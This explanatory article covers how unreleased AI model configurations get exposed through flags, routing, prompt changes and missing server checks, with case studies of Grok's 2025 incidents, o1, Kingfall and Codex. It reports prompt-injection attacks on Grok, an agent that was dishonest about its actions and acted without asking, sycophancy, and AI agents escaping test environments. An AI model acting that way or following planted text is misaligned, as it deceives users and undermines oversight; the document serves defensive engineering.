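# Exposure of unreleased AI model configurations through deployment errors

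## What an unreleased configuration is and how it becomes public

Companies that offer AI chatbots also run versions that the public cannot use. A new model may be in testing while an old one is being retired, the company's researchers may work with a copy that lacks training to refuse harmful requests, and a few vetted customers may have a version with looser restrictions. Occasionally one of these reaches people it was not meant for, because of a faulty change or a missing check, or because someone went looking for it.

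A model configuration is everything that determines how a served model behaves: the weights (the numbers learned in training), the system prompt (the operator's instructions, given to the model before the user's message), the settings, the tools, the safety filters and the routing. A configuration is non-public if the company does not intend the public to reach it. It is exposed when the public learns of it, gets answers from it, or becomes able to call it.

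### What decides the answer to a chat message

When a user sends a message in a chat app, the app passes it to the company's servers along with a model ID, the name software uses to request a particular model. For example, `claude-fable-5-2` is the ID of a model that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, launched in November 2026. Anthropic promises developers in *Model IDs and versioning* that each ID refers to one fixed snapshot of a model and that new weights come with a new ID. Some shorter names for older models are instead aliases that point to the newest snapshot.

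In many chat apps the message then goes to a router, software that decides which model receives it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, its router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request from the user. People who had hit their usage limit got smaller versions of both. By late September OpenAI was also testing a switch to a different model for sensitive or emotional messages, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced. Turley said the switch happened message by message, so two consecutive replies in the same chat could come from different models.

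The server also puts the system prompt before the conversation. In the Claude apps, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, this text supplies current facts, such as which models the company offers, and encourages certain behaviour. Anthropic revises it from time to time, but the revisions do not affect the API, through which other companies' software calls the same models. For current models, Anthropic publishes only the version of the prompt used in some chats with web search off.

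Settings are sent with the request or come from defaults. Reasoning effort, for example, controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's developer guide to its GPT-6 models lists six levels, from `none` to `max`, with `medium` as the default. Other settings determine how much text the model can take in at once (the context window) and how the system picks each next word from the model's probabilities. Tools such as web search, code execution and screen control let a model do things it could otherwise only write about. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, customers' administrators have been able to turn off the web page fetching tool across their whole organisation since October 2026.

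The model is surrounded by safety filters. Many of them are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 writes the reply and the user is notified, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Such a filter also routes requests between models, so someone who tried "Fable 5" that month with questions about viruses mostly got replies from Opus 4.8.

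Only training changes the weights. A company can alter everything else on the path within hours, and the public may notice the result before the company does. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to a model's weights. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had taken earlier actions. On April 16, the company added a line to the system prompt that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and most final answers at 100. The line had passed several weeks of internal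 testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt one at a time. One test showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line four days after adding it. The API was unaffected, so the same weights worked normally there while Claude Code performed poorly.

A model's weights can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, each involving new training. The April 2025 update made the model flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI first changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the effect, then took about 24 hours to return to the previous version of the model. Judging whether a release was safe requires knowing the whole configuration, because the model's name identifies very little of it.

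### Deploying and releasing

Deploying something means putting it on live servers, while releasing it means letting users reach it. Many teams do both in one step, but Shore explains in *AoAD2 Practice*, a guide for programmers, why others cannot. If a team continually merges everybody's work into one shared version of the code and puts that version live, it has nowhere else to keep the unfinished parts, so they go live too, switched off.

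A feature flag is a switch that turns a feature on or off for some users without new code. For each request, the program checks whether the flag is on and runs the old or new code accordingly. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, illustrates the usual sequence with an invented team. The flag is off for everybody at first, then on for staff, whom the server recognises by a special cookie in their browsers, then for a random 1% of users while the team compares them with the rest, and finally for everyone. The new code is on the live servers long before that last step, as what Hodgson calls "latent code", and only the flag keeps the public from using it. Because the cookie is sent by the user's own browser, keeping the feature private depends on what else the server checks.

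Flags tend to stay in the code after they are no longer needed. In *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, Tërnava (2026) counted flags in the histories of two large open-source programs, GitLab and Kubernetes. In August 2025 GitLab had 403 active flags and Kubernetes had 155, and developers of both had been adding flags faster than they removed them. The median flag lasted 185 days in GitLab and 734 in Kubernetes. These counts include every flag still in the code, even those already on for everybody, so they don't measure the number of hidden features. Neither program is an AI product, but a fast-moving AI company probably has some forgotten flags.

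AI companies also have reasons to keep unreleased configurations live. Some tests need real users. OpenAI's 2025 review of a new ChatGPT model ended with a trial on a small number of users, after the safety checks. Partners want to try a model before launch, as the payments company Stripe did with Fable 5. Companies also need to prepare the products that use a model, and Anthropic began tuning Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before that model came out. Companies keep old versions available for rollback, which means returning a live system to an earlier version. OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update in a day because the previous model was still available.

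Companies often release a model to different users at different times. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, access for Enterprise customers was off until their own administrators turned it on, according to the announcement that 9to5Mac quoted. Until then, the model was deployed but unreleased for employees of those customers, while other people were already using it.

### Kinds of non-public configuration and of exposure

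Four kinds of configuration are off limits to the public:

- Unreleased: the company has not opened it to users and may never do so. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and then cancelled, as Pearl reported in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026).
- Retired: the public once had it. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement from its API on November 30, 2026.
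- Internal: the company made it for its own use. A helpful-only variant, a version of a model without training to refuse harmful requests, is the usual example.
- Restricted: only chosen users may have it. Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public at its launch in September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

These labels describe who may use a configuration, which can have the same weights as the publicly available one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as "two configurations" of one model with identical weights. Everyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, is for vetted people and organisations.

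Forms of exposure differ in how much control an outsider gets, and some reveal only information. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in March 2026 drafts about an unreleased Claude model were found in a data store that Anthropic had left open to anyone. The same month, the company revealed features it had not launched by shipping Claude Code with a source map, a debugging file that links compressed published code back to the readable original.

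In other cases, users get answers from the wrong configuration. In August 2025, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming, much longer context window, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The affected users had done nothing unusual, and their only sign of the error was poorer answers. Anthropic now warns developers that changes to its serving systems can cause "minor differences" in behaviour under an unchanged model ID, though the effect on these users was more than minor.

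An outsider who can call a configuration is in a much stronger position, and can send it any request until someone cuts off access. In November 2024, ChatGPT users could briefly use OpenAI's full o1 model before launch by changing a web address, and in April 2026 a small group of outsiders could use Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Leaked information can lead to this kind of access. A request needs the model's ID, and if the server does not check who is asking, knowing the ID is enough. Exposure, in which people reach a model, differs from AI agents escaping their test environments and reaching other people's systems, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in 2026.

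### Accident and intent

An exposure alone gives little evidence of whether it was intentional. Anthropic attributed the open data store to "human error" in the configuration of its content management system, the software that holds material for its website. But companies also show people unreleased work on purpose. OpenAI's small trials are deliberate, and so was the safety routing of September 2025, which drew strong reactions from users before Turley explained it. Users see the same thing in a test like that as in a routing fault, because the product keeps its name while its answers change. A deliberate preview is a small release and needs the safety checks of a release. A third possibility is that an employee changes a live configuration without permission, which is how xAI explained some of the strange output of its chatbot Grok in 2025.

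Users' intentions vary just as much. A Sonnet 4 user whose message went to the wrong server did nothing to seek access. Somebody who clicks on an unfamiliar model in a menu has found it by accident, while somebody who edits web addresses or tries a series of guessed model IDs is searching deliberately. Intent matters legally and affects what users are likely to do next, but it matters much less for the repair, because the same missing check lets in both curious and hostile users.

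### Why some exposures do more harm than others

A leaked feature name spoils a surprise the company had planned, but wrong routing somewhat lowers the quality users get, often until the company works out what they are complaining about.

Exposure is more serious when the company has held a configuration back for a reason. GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users about what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking, and at times used outside tools where that might be unsafe. Pearl, who takes these details from the *Wall Street Journal*, thinks the model "mostly just screwed up" and sees no tendency to go rogue. That seems fair, but a careless agent with access to somebody's files can still do damage, first of all to its own user.

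Deliberate misuse is the larger worry, and the risk depends on which protections are missing. Safety training, which is built into the model's weights, leads it to refuse harmful requests. Filters and monitoring add a second layer outside the model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of models that ran without "the classifiers and monitoring we usually implement to prevent misuse" but kept their safety training, so they were not helpful-only versions. A helpful-only variant also lacks the safety training. Companies build such variants because testing for dangerous abilities is of little use if the model refuses the task. Anthropic, for example, ran a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 through a simulated influence campaign.

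Anthropic does not always use these words so carefully. Its system card for Mythos 5.1 describes the helpful-only version as free of any safeguards, and a paragraph later applies "no safeguards" to Mythos 5.1 itself, although the card's summary says that model has "more permissive safeguards" in some fields. In an incident account, "without safeguards" can therefore mean that the model still refuses many requests or that it refuses almost none.

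The outer layer alone can make a very large difference. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. Mythos 5 is the same model with those classifiers lifted, and at its launch Anthropic called it the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity. The tests included no attempts to get around the classifiers, which real attackers would certainly make. Anthropic thinks it is likely impossible to rule out every bypass, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough to catch. Someone who gains access to Mythos 5 doesn't need a bypass. Lifting the classifiers matters less in a weaker model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 for anyone to use, with no filter to block requests for help with cyberattacks.

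## Reviewing changes to system prompts and the code that assembles them

A system prompt is quick to change and is often one of a model's safeguards. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, Elon Musk's company xAI (2025) lists system prompts as a safeguard alongside safety training and filters, and uses them to repeat its refusal policy to the model and tell it not to deceive users. An edit to such a prompt deserves as much care as a change to a filter. xAI's chatbot Grok, which also answers posts on the social network X when people tag it, misbehaved in public three times in 2025 after changes to its prompt. By xAI's account, the third and worst case began with a change to code, and the prompt text at fault was old.

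### How a live prompt is put together

A program builds the system prompt for each request from a template, a text file with gaps and conditions in it. xAI writes Grok's templates in Jinja, a common template language, and keeps copies in a public repository. Volcengine (2025), a Chinese developer site, reproduced the May 2025 template for the Grok 3 chat assistant. With that template, the program includes a line saying that the model can search the web and X unless the `disable_search` setting is on. It includes some lines about remembering earlier conversations only if `enable_memory` is on. Two users can therefore get different prompts from the same template.

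The program may also add facts about the user to the prompt. In late 2024, Grok's prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, Willison reported, citing security researcher Johann Rehberger. Rehberger showed that an attacker could plant text where Grok would read it and use those facts to target specific users, for example by making Grok tell one person that it was unavailable.

The model also receives retrieved text: the post that Grok is answering, the thread around it, and any search results. All of this arrives as one long text, and the model has no reliable way to tell instructions from other material. In February 2025, when Grok 3 apparently searched X for every response, Fabian Stelzer posted a nonsense word together with a disguised request for a haiku. Anyone who then used the word in a question to Grok got a haiku. Grok 4 had a similar problem that July. It has no surname,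 so when people asked for one, it searched the internet and gave a name from a viral meme about Grok. To fix this, xAI added another instruction to the prompt, telling the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Willison reproduced the instruction.

The assembled prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write. It changes when somebody edits the template, changes a setting, alters the code that assembles the prompt, or posts something on X that the code then retrieves. A reviewer who checks only the template file will miss the other changes.

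### February 2025: an instruction to ignore critical sources

In February 2025, shortly after the launch of Grok 3, users on X found that Grok had an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed this and said an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out. Babuschkin said Musk was not involved, and added that "the system is working as it should", since xAI let users see Grok's prompts.

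That reading is generous. Openness did lead to a quick repair, but one employee had been able to change what Grok told the public about the company's owner and the president of the United States, and it was users who caught the change. In its December 2025 framework, xAI still says that public scrutiny on X speeds up its work on risks. That may well be true, but users can find a fault this way only after it has reached them.

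### May 2025: an edit that went around review

For several hours on May 14, Grok answered unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about attacks on white people there. When somebody asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary, it discussed South African farmers and an anti-apartheid song. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The modification, xAI said late the next day, directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic.

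xAI did not name the person or publish the added text. Grok itself supplied a version, in which the prompt told it to accept the narrative as real and to work it into replies "even if the query is unrelated". The wording fits the behaviour very well, but a chatbot's report of its own instructions is weak evidence, as the DeepLearning.AI article *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* pointed out. Grok also expressed doubt that six million Jews died in the Holocaust, and xAI put that down to the same edit.

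Unlike in February, the company said it had a review process and that someone had circumvented it. It promised to add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish the prompts. When it promised the extra checks, the company did not mention changes to the code that assembles the prompt.

### July 2025: old instructions come back

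By xAI's account, the July incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7, with an update to an "upstream code path", code that runs before the bot's own and feeds into it. The update appended retired instructions to the model's input, where they stayed for 16 hours. xAI's engineers later removed lines one by one to find the cause, and blamed three of them. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reprints all three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response. The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

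Those lines would do little harm on most posts. In a thread full of extremists, however, following the instruction to reflect the tone meant writing like an extremist, and every reply Grok posted became part of the thread it read next. xAI gave a similar explanation, saying that the bot reinforced whatever leanings users had already brought to the thread, including hate speech.

LAist's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), an NPR report, describes how Grok linked a woman in a screenshot to an apparently unrelated account and then remarked on the account's surname, Steinberg, with a phrase that implies Jews are behind everything bad. When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok answered with a string of stereotypes. In another thread, a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok chose Hitler. Neo-Nazi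 accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reports that one user asked for and received instructions for breaking into a Minnesota lawyer's home, along with an estimate of when the lawyer would be asleep. Other users joined in, and the lawyer counted hundreds of posts about assault and murder.

Provocation doesn't explain all of Grok's antisemitic replies, since Engadget notes that some were unprompted. CBS News found that Grok wrote several times that it had identified the wrong person and then returned to the same theme, sometimes in the same conversation.

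xAI said it noticed the replies on the morning of July 8. At about 3:13 that afternoon it switched the bot off on X. It then deleted the appended instructions, rebuilt the system around them, and replayed the posts and threads that had set Grok off to check that they no longer did. It also announced a block on hate speech before Grok posts, more monitoring, and new steps before release, without giving much detail about any of these.

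### What the evidence about July can decide

Several facts fit poorly with this account. In June, Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to work on it. On July 4, three days before the code update, he announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. xAI then edited the published prompt on Sunday, July 6, at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. One new line told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, and another told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. xAI removed the second line on Tuesday night but later blamed different text.

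The public record partly supports xAI's claim that old instructions came back. xAI's list of the revived instructions includes a line that calls Grok "extremely skeptical" and warns it against deferring blindly to mainstream authority or media. Saeedy found the same wording in the prompt that xAI published on May 16, and reports that a complete rewrite had replaced that prompt by July 6. So at least one revived line had been live and had then gone out of use, as xAI said. Willison could not find the line about offending people who are politically correct anywhere in the published history. Its absence is weak evidence against xAI's account, because publication began only in May and a line retired before then would never have appeared. xAI also updated the public copies by hand, as Willison pointed out, so they may not have matched what was running.

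It is harder to tell which change caused Grok's extremist replies. About 31 hours passed between the published edit and the code update, and the surge in those replies came after the update, which supports xAI's explanation. But the edited prompt was still in use when the code was updated, so the two changes may have caused the replies together. xAI had removed both by the time Grok returned, so its recovery doesn't show which one was responsible. xAI restored a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers on July 15, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, but that doesn't isolate the prompt's effect either, because a new block on hate speech was in place.

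Some people doubt that a prompt could do this alone. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, said a change in training was the more likely cause. If one prompt was all that kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, Messing said, that would be like "attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". The programmer Ian Bicking told Willison that other companies' models don't turn into Nazis because of a small change to a prompt. xAI insists that the fault started with the code update and was independent of the underlying model. That can be true even if Messing and Bicking are right that a better-trained model would not have produced Nazi rhetoric after the update.

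An experiment could separate these explanations. It would keep the weights and the threads fixed and run four prompts: one with the July 6 lines, one with the revived lines, one with both and one with neither. It would then repeat the runs with an earlier set of weights. xAI reported experiments roughly like the first set of runs but released no results. According to The Decoder, the *New York Times* tested political slant in a similar way, giving the model Grok's historical prompts through the API and asking 41 political questions under each. By the July 11 version, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. This is good evidence that prompt text alone can shift Grok's answers a long way, but it doesn't show what caused the July outbreak, because survey questions are very different from a thread of neo-Nazis.

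There is also no public evidence of who made the code update, why, or whether it was part of the improvement that Musk had announced. Within days, members of the House of Representatives asked about the recent changes, the reasons for them and the safeguards already in place (Jewish Insider, *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds*, 2025). Fourteen senators and two representatives also wrote to Musk on July 21. In their letter, hosted by the U.S. Senate (2025), they recalled the promise that nobody would be able to change Grok's prompts without review, and asked: "What checks and measures did xAI enact?"

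xAI's July statement describes tests that it normally runs before changing the bot, including attacks by its own testers, but leaves out whether the July 7 update went through them. xAI could have kept its May promise about prompt edits to the letter and still had the July incident, because the change was in code. The promise of monitoring around the clock is harder to square with the timeline. The update went live late at night, and xAI dates its first observation to the following morning.

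### Knight Capital and the reused switch

The best-documented case of dead code running again is from finance. On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because it had used one switch for two different purposes. The details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 programmers moved the code that counted the shares Power Peg had bought or sold, and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards. With the counter moved, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything called it.

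In July 2012 Knight Capital wrote new code for a stock exchange programme and reused a flag that had once turned on older code called Power Peg. The new code was supposed to replace the old on all eight servers, but a technician missed one, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly, but the flag turned on Power Peg on the eighth. In about 45 minutes that server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, covering 397 million shares.

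Starting at about 8 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Engineers who suspected the new code then made the problem worse by removing it from the seven healthy servers. Those servers still had Power Peg, and began to run it too because orders with the flag kept arriving.

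If xAI's account is right, the Grok incident closely resembles Knight's. Both companies stopped using something, left it where a program could reach it, and later changed other code in a way that reactivated it. Knight's failed repair also shows the risk of rolling back, because an old version is safe only under the settings it was built for, and those may have changed since. The SEC also faulted Knight for responding to each earlier error with changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". The same criticism applies to the first of xAI's promises in May, which addressed unauthorised edits to the prompt but not the surrounding code.

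### A procedure for prompt changes

The first step is to keep the prompt templates, the settings and the code that combines them in version control, software that stores every version of a file along with who changed it and when. Servers should load prompts only from there. If engineers can also change the prompt directly on the live system, the history will be incomplete, and the company may have to infer its own prompt from the bot's behaviour.

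A second person then has to approve each change, and software has to enforce this. A rule that employees should ask first did not help in February. The repository can block any change that lacks approval from someone other than its author, and the release system can digitally sign what it approves. The servers then reject any prompt without a valid signature. The same restriction has to apply to senior staff and to anyone who can alter it. For emergencies, the usual argument for an exception, it is enough to let one person switch the bot off or restore a recently approved version whose assembled prompt somebody has checked under today's settings.

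Programmers should delete retired instructions from the code. They often keep old text behind a flag in case they want it again, but version control already preserves it, so they lose almost nothing by deleting it. A new feature should get a new flag and never reuse an old flag's name. The long lives of flags in GitLab and Kubernetes suggest that old flags won't get removed by default, so each flag needs an owner and a removal date.

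An approver reading a code change may not be able to tell that it alters the prompt. To catch such changes, the company has to compare the fully assembled prompts from before and after. It keeps a fixed set of sample requests, with stored posts and search results in place of live ones, and builds the prompt for each request with both the old code and the new. Any difference between the two prompts must come from the change under review.

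Suppose a company runs a bot on a social network. Its template has a gap for style notes, which the program fills from another file if a setting called `casual_style` is on. The company retired the notes in spring by deleting the setting, since the program treated a missing setting as off. In summer a developer replaces the part of the program that reads settings. The new version treats a missing setting as on. Nobody has touched the template or the style notes, and the developer's change mentions neither of them. The comparison shows this, with a plus sign before each new line:

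```
  You answer questions from users of a social network.
  Be accurate, and give sources for disputed claims.
+ Match the mood of the thread.
+ Make people want to reply.
+ Do not repeat what the post already says.
  The thread follows.
```

The approver can ask where three lines came from without understanding how the program reads settings. An approver who thinks about an angry thread will also see that the first line is dangerous.

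Ten on-off settings allow 1,024 different prompts, and twenty allow more than a million. Assembling a prompt doesn't require running the model, so checking a thousand takes little computing. With twenty settings, a company can check every combination its products use, plus a sample that covers every pair of settings. On live servers, it can compute a fingerprint of each prompt, leaving out the user's details and the retrieved posts. A fingerprint is a short code that changes whenever the text does. Any fingerprint that is not on the approved list should set off an alarm. This would also expose a server that had missed an update, as Knight's eighth server did.

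The last step is to run the new prompt on the actual model with hostile inputs. For a bot like Grok, these should include whole threads, with abusive posts and the bot's own earlier replies, because single questions don't reproduce the way the July conversations escalated. The test set should permanently include threads from past incidents, and it should also include ordinary questions, as the May incident showed. Finding rare failures takes many tests. If a faulty prompt produces an extremist reply to one hostile post in 1,000, a set of 100 posts will miss the problem about 90% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes about 3,000 posts. Even a large set finds only the kinds of failure its authors thought of. Staged rollout, which gives a change to a small share of users first, is meant to catch some of the rest.

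Applied to the three incidents, and taking xAI's explanations as correct, the steps would have worked roughly as follows:

| Step | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version control | Identifies the author and makes the repair quick, but doesn't stop the edit | Same, if servers load prompts only from the repository | Records a change in code, with no sign of it in the template's history |
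| Second approver | Stops the edit, unless the approver agrees with it | Stops the edit, if nobody can get around the approval | Helps only if the approver sees the assembled prompt |
| Deletion of retired instructions | No effect | No effect | Prevents the incident, as there is nothing left to revive |
| Comparison of assembled prompts | Shows the new instruction | Shows it before release, or by fingerprint if somebody edits the live prompt | Shows the revived lines before release |
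| Hostile and ordinary test inputs | Catches it only with a question about who spreads misinformation | Catches it with almost any question | Probably catches it with threads of extremist posts |

The July 6 edit was different because xAI published it and kept similar wording after the outbreak. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims but now demanded "empirical evidence". An approver who shared the company's aims would presumably have passed the July 6 edit, and a comparison of prompts would have shown exactly what its author intended. Only the tests could have given xAI a reason to hold it back.

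## Checking on the server who may use which model

A company can review every change to its prompts and still expose an unreleased model. A chat app shows each user a menu of models and sends the chosen model's ID to the server with the message. If the server answers every ID it recognises, users can bypass the menu and reach an unreleased model on the live servers by sending its ID themselves.

The model menu in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, does little to restrict which models users can request. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Model Catalogue Architecture*, the terminal version combines three lists of models: one built into the program, one from the server at startup, and one from a file on the user's computer. The user's file overrides the other two lists. Users can also skip the menu and request a model directly by entering `codex -m` followed by its ID, according to OpenAI's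 *Codex Models*. If the ID is on none of the lists, Codex uses cautious settings, such as a small context window, and sends the request to the server, which accepts or refuses it.

This is a reasonable design for a program that people install and seldom update. In *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144*, sayan-oai explained that copies of Codex 0.144 still carried the old details of the GPT-5.6 models after OpenAI revised them. An installed menu may be out of date or edited by its user, so the server has to decide who may use which model.

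### Established names for the fault

The fault is much older than chatbots. MITRE, an American nonprofit, lists it in its catalogue of software weaknesses as CWE-425, "direct request" or "forced browsing". MITRE's *Direct Request ('Forced Browsing')* defines it as a web application's failure to enforce authorisation on all its restricted addresses, scripts or files. According to the entry in CVE Find's *CWE-425 Details*, the usual cause is a false assumption that people can reach a resource only "through a given navigation path". The programmer therefore checks authorisation on that path but not at the resource itself.

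The fifth entry on the OWASP foundation's list of common API security risks is broken function level authorisation, in which the server relies on the user's app to call only permitted functions. Attackers work out the hidden functions and call them directly. *API 05:2023 — Broken function level authorization* recommends denying all access by default and never relying on the app to enforce the rules.

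The ninth entry, OWASP's *API9:2023 Improper Inventory Management*, covers old versions and test systems that keep running because nobody has a list of them or a plan for retiring them. It warns that attackers can use an old version to reach the same live data as the current one. Suppose a social network limits how often anyone can guess a password-reset code, but enforces the limit in a separate component that covers only the main address. A forgotten beta address running the same software would have no limit. At an AI company, a forgotten address might give access to the current models without their filters.

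### o1 and the web address

From September 2024, paying ChatGPT users had access to a preview and a smaller version of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, but not the full model. The Decoder reported that on Friday, November 1, users on X discovered they could apparently open the full model with a ChatGPT address ending in `?model=o1`. This worked for about two hours, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s o1 model leaked on Friday and it is wild*.

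People used the time mainly to test images, which the preview could not read. The model solved one picture puzzle after nearly two minutes and described a photograph of a SpaceX launch element by element. TechRadar's *ChatGPT o1 model briefly escapes preview mode* (2024) adds that the model transcribed a screenshot of a text conversation, including the emojis. Another user gave it a data file too large for the preview.

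OpenAI told Tangermann, in *OpenAI Accidentally Leaked Its Upcoming o1 Model*, that it had been "preparing limited external access" to o1 and "ran into an issue", which it had since fixed. OpenAI did not describe the issue or, according to Tom's Guide, confirm which version people had reached. Users still seem right that it was the full o1, since the name in the address matched and the model could do things the preview could not. OpenAI had probably put o1 on its live servers for a small group without a working check on who belonged to it.

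The full model came out on December 5. According to its system card (OpenAI, 2024), outside testers and the tests for dangerous capabilities used a near-final version, while the main refusal tests used the December release. Those refusal scores therefore may not apply to whatever version people were using in November. The finished o1 also did worse than the older GPT-4o on requests that combined text and an image, avoiding unsafe output in 96% of tests compared with 99%.

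### Kingfall and the "confidential" label

Around June 5, 2025, a model named Kingfall appeared in the menu of AI Studio, the website where developers try Google's models. It was labeled "confidential", but any user could run it. TestingCatalog's *Google’s Kingfall model briefly goes live on AI Studio before lockdown* reports that Google removed it after about 20 minutes. By then users had found that it accepted images and files, had a context window of 65,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and drew unusually good vector graphics from simple prompts.

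They guessed that Kingfall was the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro or a model specialised in coding. In *Accessing Gemini KingFall*, a thread on Google's developer forum, kaisong_hu asked whether anyone could still use it. A reply suggested a configuration mistake or a leak from internal testing, but noted that there was no official explanation. The label had apparently appeared before. A user in another thread, *“Confidential” tag keeps popping up under models every now and then*, described seeing it occasionally, although the person who answered had not.

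Kingfall, a confidential model, appeared in the site's menu, and the server accepted requests for it from anyone on the site. Hiding the menu entry would not have stopped the server from accepting them.

### The Codex menu in 2026

In April 2026, some Codex users with Pro subscriptions found unfamiliar names in the model menu. PiunikaWeb (2026) lists GPT-5.5, oai-2.1, arcanine and several versions of glacier-alpha. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, adds Heisenberg, which was described as a model for life sciences research. The names soon disappeared, but one developer said GPT-5.5 had already solved a problem in three minutes that had previously taken four hours, and another had used it to design a web page.

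PiunikaWeb quotes no explanation from OpenAI. A user who took screenshots guessed that the company had put its internal test environment on the public servers, which fits the list of names. The best support for the users' story comes from The Information, which reported that OpenAI "accidentally made a slate of its own unreleased models available" in Codex. Miller (2026), in *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, calls this a "UI-level exposure", meaning one that affected only the user interface. Nobody got the weights, but if people got answers from unreleased models, that term understates the problem, because the server had failed as well as the menu. The users' tests alone can't settle which model answered them, because a fast reply under the name GPT-5.5 could have come from another model.

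OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its paying subscribers on April 23, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026), so the exposure gave a few people an early look at a model that was nearly ready. The other models named are more worrying because there is no public evidence of whether they had finished safety training or which filters covered them. Filters matter particularly for a model that specialises in biology.

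In July, users found three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, in the code of the Codex app, and one person posted a video of the menu with all three in it. But the server apparently would not run them, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *趁火打劫！GPT-5.6三大模型全曝，或定档7月7日* (2026). The stakes were higher than in April because in late June OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, at the administration's request (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

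### What the server should check

The server has to make the same decision for every request, whichever app sent it. In outline:

```
handle(name, caller, entry_point):
    model = resolve(name)
    row   = register.find(model, entry_point)
    if there is no row:                      refuse
    if row.state is unreleased or retired:   refuse
    if caller is not in row.allowed:         refuse
    if a filter in row.filters is not on:    refuse
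    run the model
```

Resolving a name means finding the exact model it refers to. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced the name `chat-latest`, which, according to *GPT-5.5 Instant and chat-latest* (Vaughan, 2026), always refers to the current version of its Instant model. If a server checks permission for such a name before resolving it, pointing the name at an unreleased model gives access to everyone who may use the name. The same can happen when a router or a fallback chooses the model, so the server must check permission for the model that will write the answer.

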